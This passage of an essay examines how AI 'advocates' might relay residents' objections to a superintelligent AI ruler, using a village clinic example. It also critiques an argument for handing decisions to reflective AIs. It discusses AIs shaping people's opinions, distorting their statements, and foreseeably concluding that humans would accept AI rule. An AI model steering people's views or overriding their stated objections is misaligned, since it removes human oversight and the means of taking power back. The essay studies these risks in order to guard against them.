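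The loss may not always matter. If all 100 people had noticed the same bus timetable, and the ruler would recognize its mistake as soon as anyone pointed it out, ten warnings would work as well as 100. But if each person knew about a problem in a different village, 90 villages would lose their only warning. The loss would also matter if the ruler took a small number of objections as a sign that little was wrong.

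Human officials filter objections partly because they have no time to read them all. A superintelligent ruler could read 300 letters almost instantly, so filtering would save it very little time. The better reason to filter is that the ruler might dismiss a sound objection because it arrived among many poor ones.

### The case for idealized objections

That risk is serious for the resident because a ruler that finds errors in two thirds of the objections it receives may start to expect errors and read the next objection less charitably. Some people also notice a real problem but can't explain it. A villager who writes only that the plan "feels wrong" may have noticed that it breaks a promise the ruler made to another village. An advocate that worked out the reason could give the ruler a specific objection to answer.

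The ruler may also have influenced what people say. If it ran the schools, the news services and the assistants people talk to every day, their agreement with its plans would prove little. Kulveit argues that economic remedies for disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from, and the same criticism applies to advocates that take those preferences as given. An advocate that asked what villagers would think without the ruler's influence might raise an objection that nobody now makes.

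Biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions in experiments, but evidence of influence on a larger scale is harder to find. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that people were answering both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The group's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no significant influence beyond a shared movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled, much more accurate than the models, and had little reason to copy them. People who depended on an AI ruler for most of what they knew might be much easier to influence.

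So neither what people currently say nor an idealized objection is a neutral baseline, because the forecast of the idealized objection starts from the same people. If the ruler has taught the resident that consultation wastes time, making her beliefs more consistent may lead her to object to consultation everywhere. To avoid this, an advocate would have to guess, with little evidence, what she would believe in a world without the ruler. Fulay and colleagues' trustees moved towards the model default even when they had a detailed biography. A dated record of what she said before the ruler took power would be a better guide.

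### Sending both versions

An advocate could send the resident's objection in her own words, alongside a reconstruction clearly labeled as the advocate's. She could withdraw either. In the version of the clinic example with the slow bus, her statement might read, "I object because my mother would be an hour from care and because nobody asked the village." The reconstruction might read, "This is her advocate's forecast, and she has not approved it. According to the map, the journey takes 25 minutes by car. If she accepted that figure, she would still object to the lack of consultation, and she might accept the closure in return for home visits."

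If the ruler receives both her statement and the reconstruction, it can see that the journey takes an hour in the first and 25 minutes in the second. It can then ask why and learn that she travels by bus. It would have no reason to ask if it received only the reconstruction, and if it received only her statement, it might look up the journey by car and dismiss her objection.

The advocate should not correct even the person's grammar. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when models improved people's posts on disputed topics such as feminism and atheism, they changed the posts' stance, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The direction of the change was moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. Atheism was an exception, because the models gave favourable opinions of it but tended to make posts less favourable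 to it. Asking a model for its opinion would therefore not always tell a user which way it was likely to shift her post.

The ruler can learn from both a resident's statement and the advocate's forecast of what she would object to on reflection, but only the statement should count as a refusal. The forecast may add a reason or suggest a remedy, but it should never cancel an objection she still makes. If she withdraws her statement but not the forecast, the advocate should ask whether she now agrees with the forecast or forgot about it.

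This arrangement could fail if the ruler relied on the forecast because it is clearer and a model wrote it. The ruler might then provide home visits, close the clinic and treat the matter as settled. An auditor could test for this by changing people's statements in some trial submissions while keeping the forecasts the same. If the ruler's decisions never changed, it was probably ignoring what people said.

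The forecast could also make a sound objection easier to dismiss. A ruler that overlooks the same thing as the advocate would take "25 minutes" as confirmation that the resident was wrong. In the filtering example, sending both versions delivers all 300 statements, but a ruler that skips every statement its advocates consider mistaken might still read only 30. The resident would then be worse off than if her advocate had sent only her words. Stating the source of each correction reduces this risk, because "by car" shows the ruler where the figure might not apply.

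Her right to withdraw a version gives her limited protection. Few Habermolt users revised their agents' opinions, and most people might ignore these forecasts too. A superintelligent ruler could also reproduce a forecast after she had withdrawn it, so withdrawal would only stop the ruler from citing it as hers. The ruler might also persuade her to withdraw her statement. An independent archive of the original statements would at least let a later reviewer see how many people had objected before the ruler spoke to them.

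### If reflective AIs should decide

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give the final say on most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good reasons to. The blogger expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, better at reasoning and fast enough to manage rapid technological change. The blogger also argues that our society is probably making serious moral mistakes, since nearly every past society committed atrocities, and that if AIs only gave advice, people would ignore it whenever it was strange or inconvenient, such as advice to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

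Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a far more capable AI's decisions to letting a beginner veto the moves of former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Handing decisions to the AI would disenfranchise people, but Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital and a human government might deny them any rights, and that democratic participation may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions.

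The chess comparison assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but McCoy and his lawyer disagreed about what a defence was for, and the lawyer's greater skill didn't settle that disagreement. The comparison is also about vetoes, and an objection can be useful without being a veto. A beginner who could never improve Carlsen's moves could still tell him that his clock was running. In the filtering example, two thirds of the objectors were wrong, so the ruler was right to trust itself over a typical objector, but it still needed to hear from the hundred who were right.

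Advocates would be useful even if Bentham's Bulldog is right that people should hand power to AIs, because the proposal is to do so only once the AIs are aligned, coherent, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values and successful at less important decisions. Until then, people would make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. Advocates could collect people's objections to the AIs' trial decisions, which would help show whether the AIs were ready. They would have to report what people said, because a similar AI's forecast of those objections would be a poor test.

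Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree before handing over power, so that no company could impose its own values. Kim and colleagues' results weaken this safeguard, since the models might agree because they share a mistake. People's objections would be another check, though not a fully independent one. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, but this is weak evidence because it covers only five topics.

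If there are no objective moral truths, the AIs would look for a compromise among the moral views that people would reach on reflection. This requires forecasting those views, as coherent extrapolated volition does, and in this case an advocate would have good reason to make its own forecast for its principal. It could argue that the AIs had misjudged what she would come to believe, and show her both forecasts.

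People would also keep some decisions for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans control the solar system and AIs decide how to use most of the rest of the universe. Under this compromise, humans would still make decisions about village clinics, and the resident's advocate could work much as before.

If humans hand power to AIs early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process for taking it back, similar to a constitutional convention. People could start that process only if advocates passed on their objections as stated. If advocates instead reported what people would object to on reflection, and the ruling AIs or similar models made those predictions, the models might conclude that everyone would, on reflection, be content to leave the AIs in charge.
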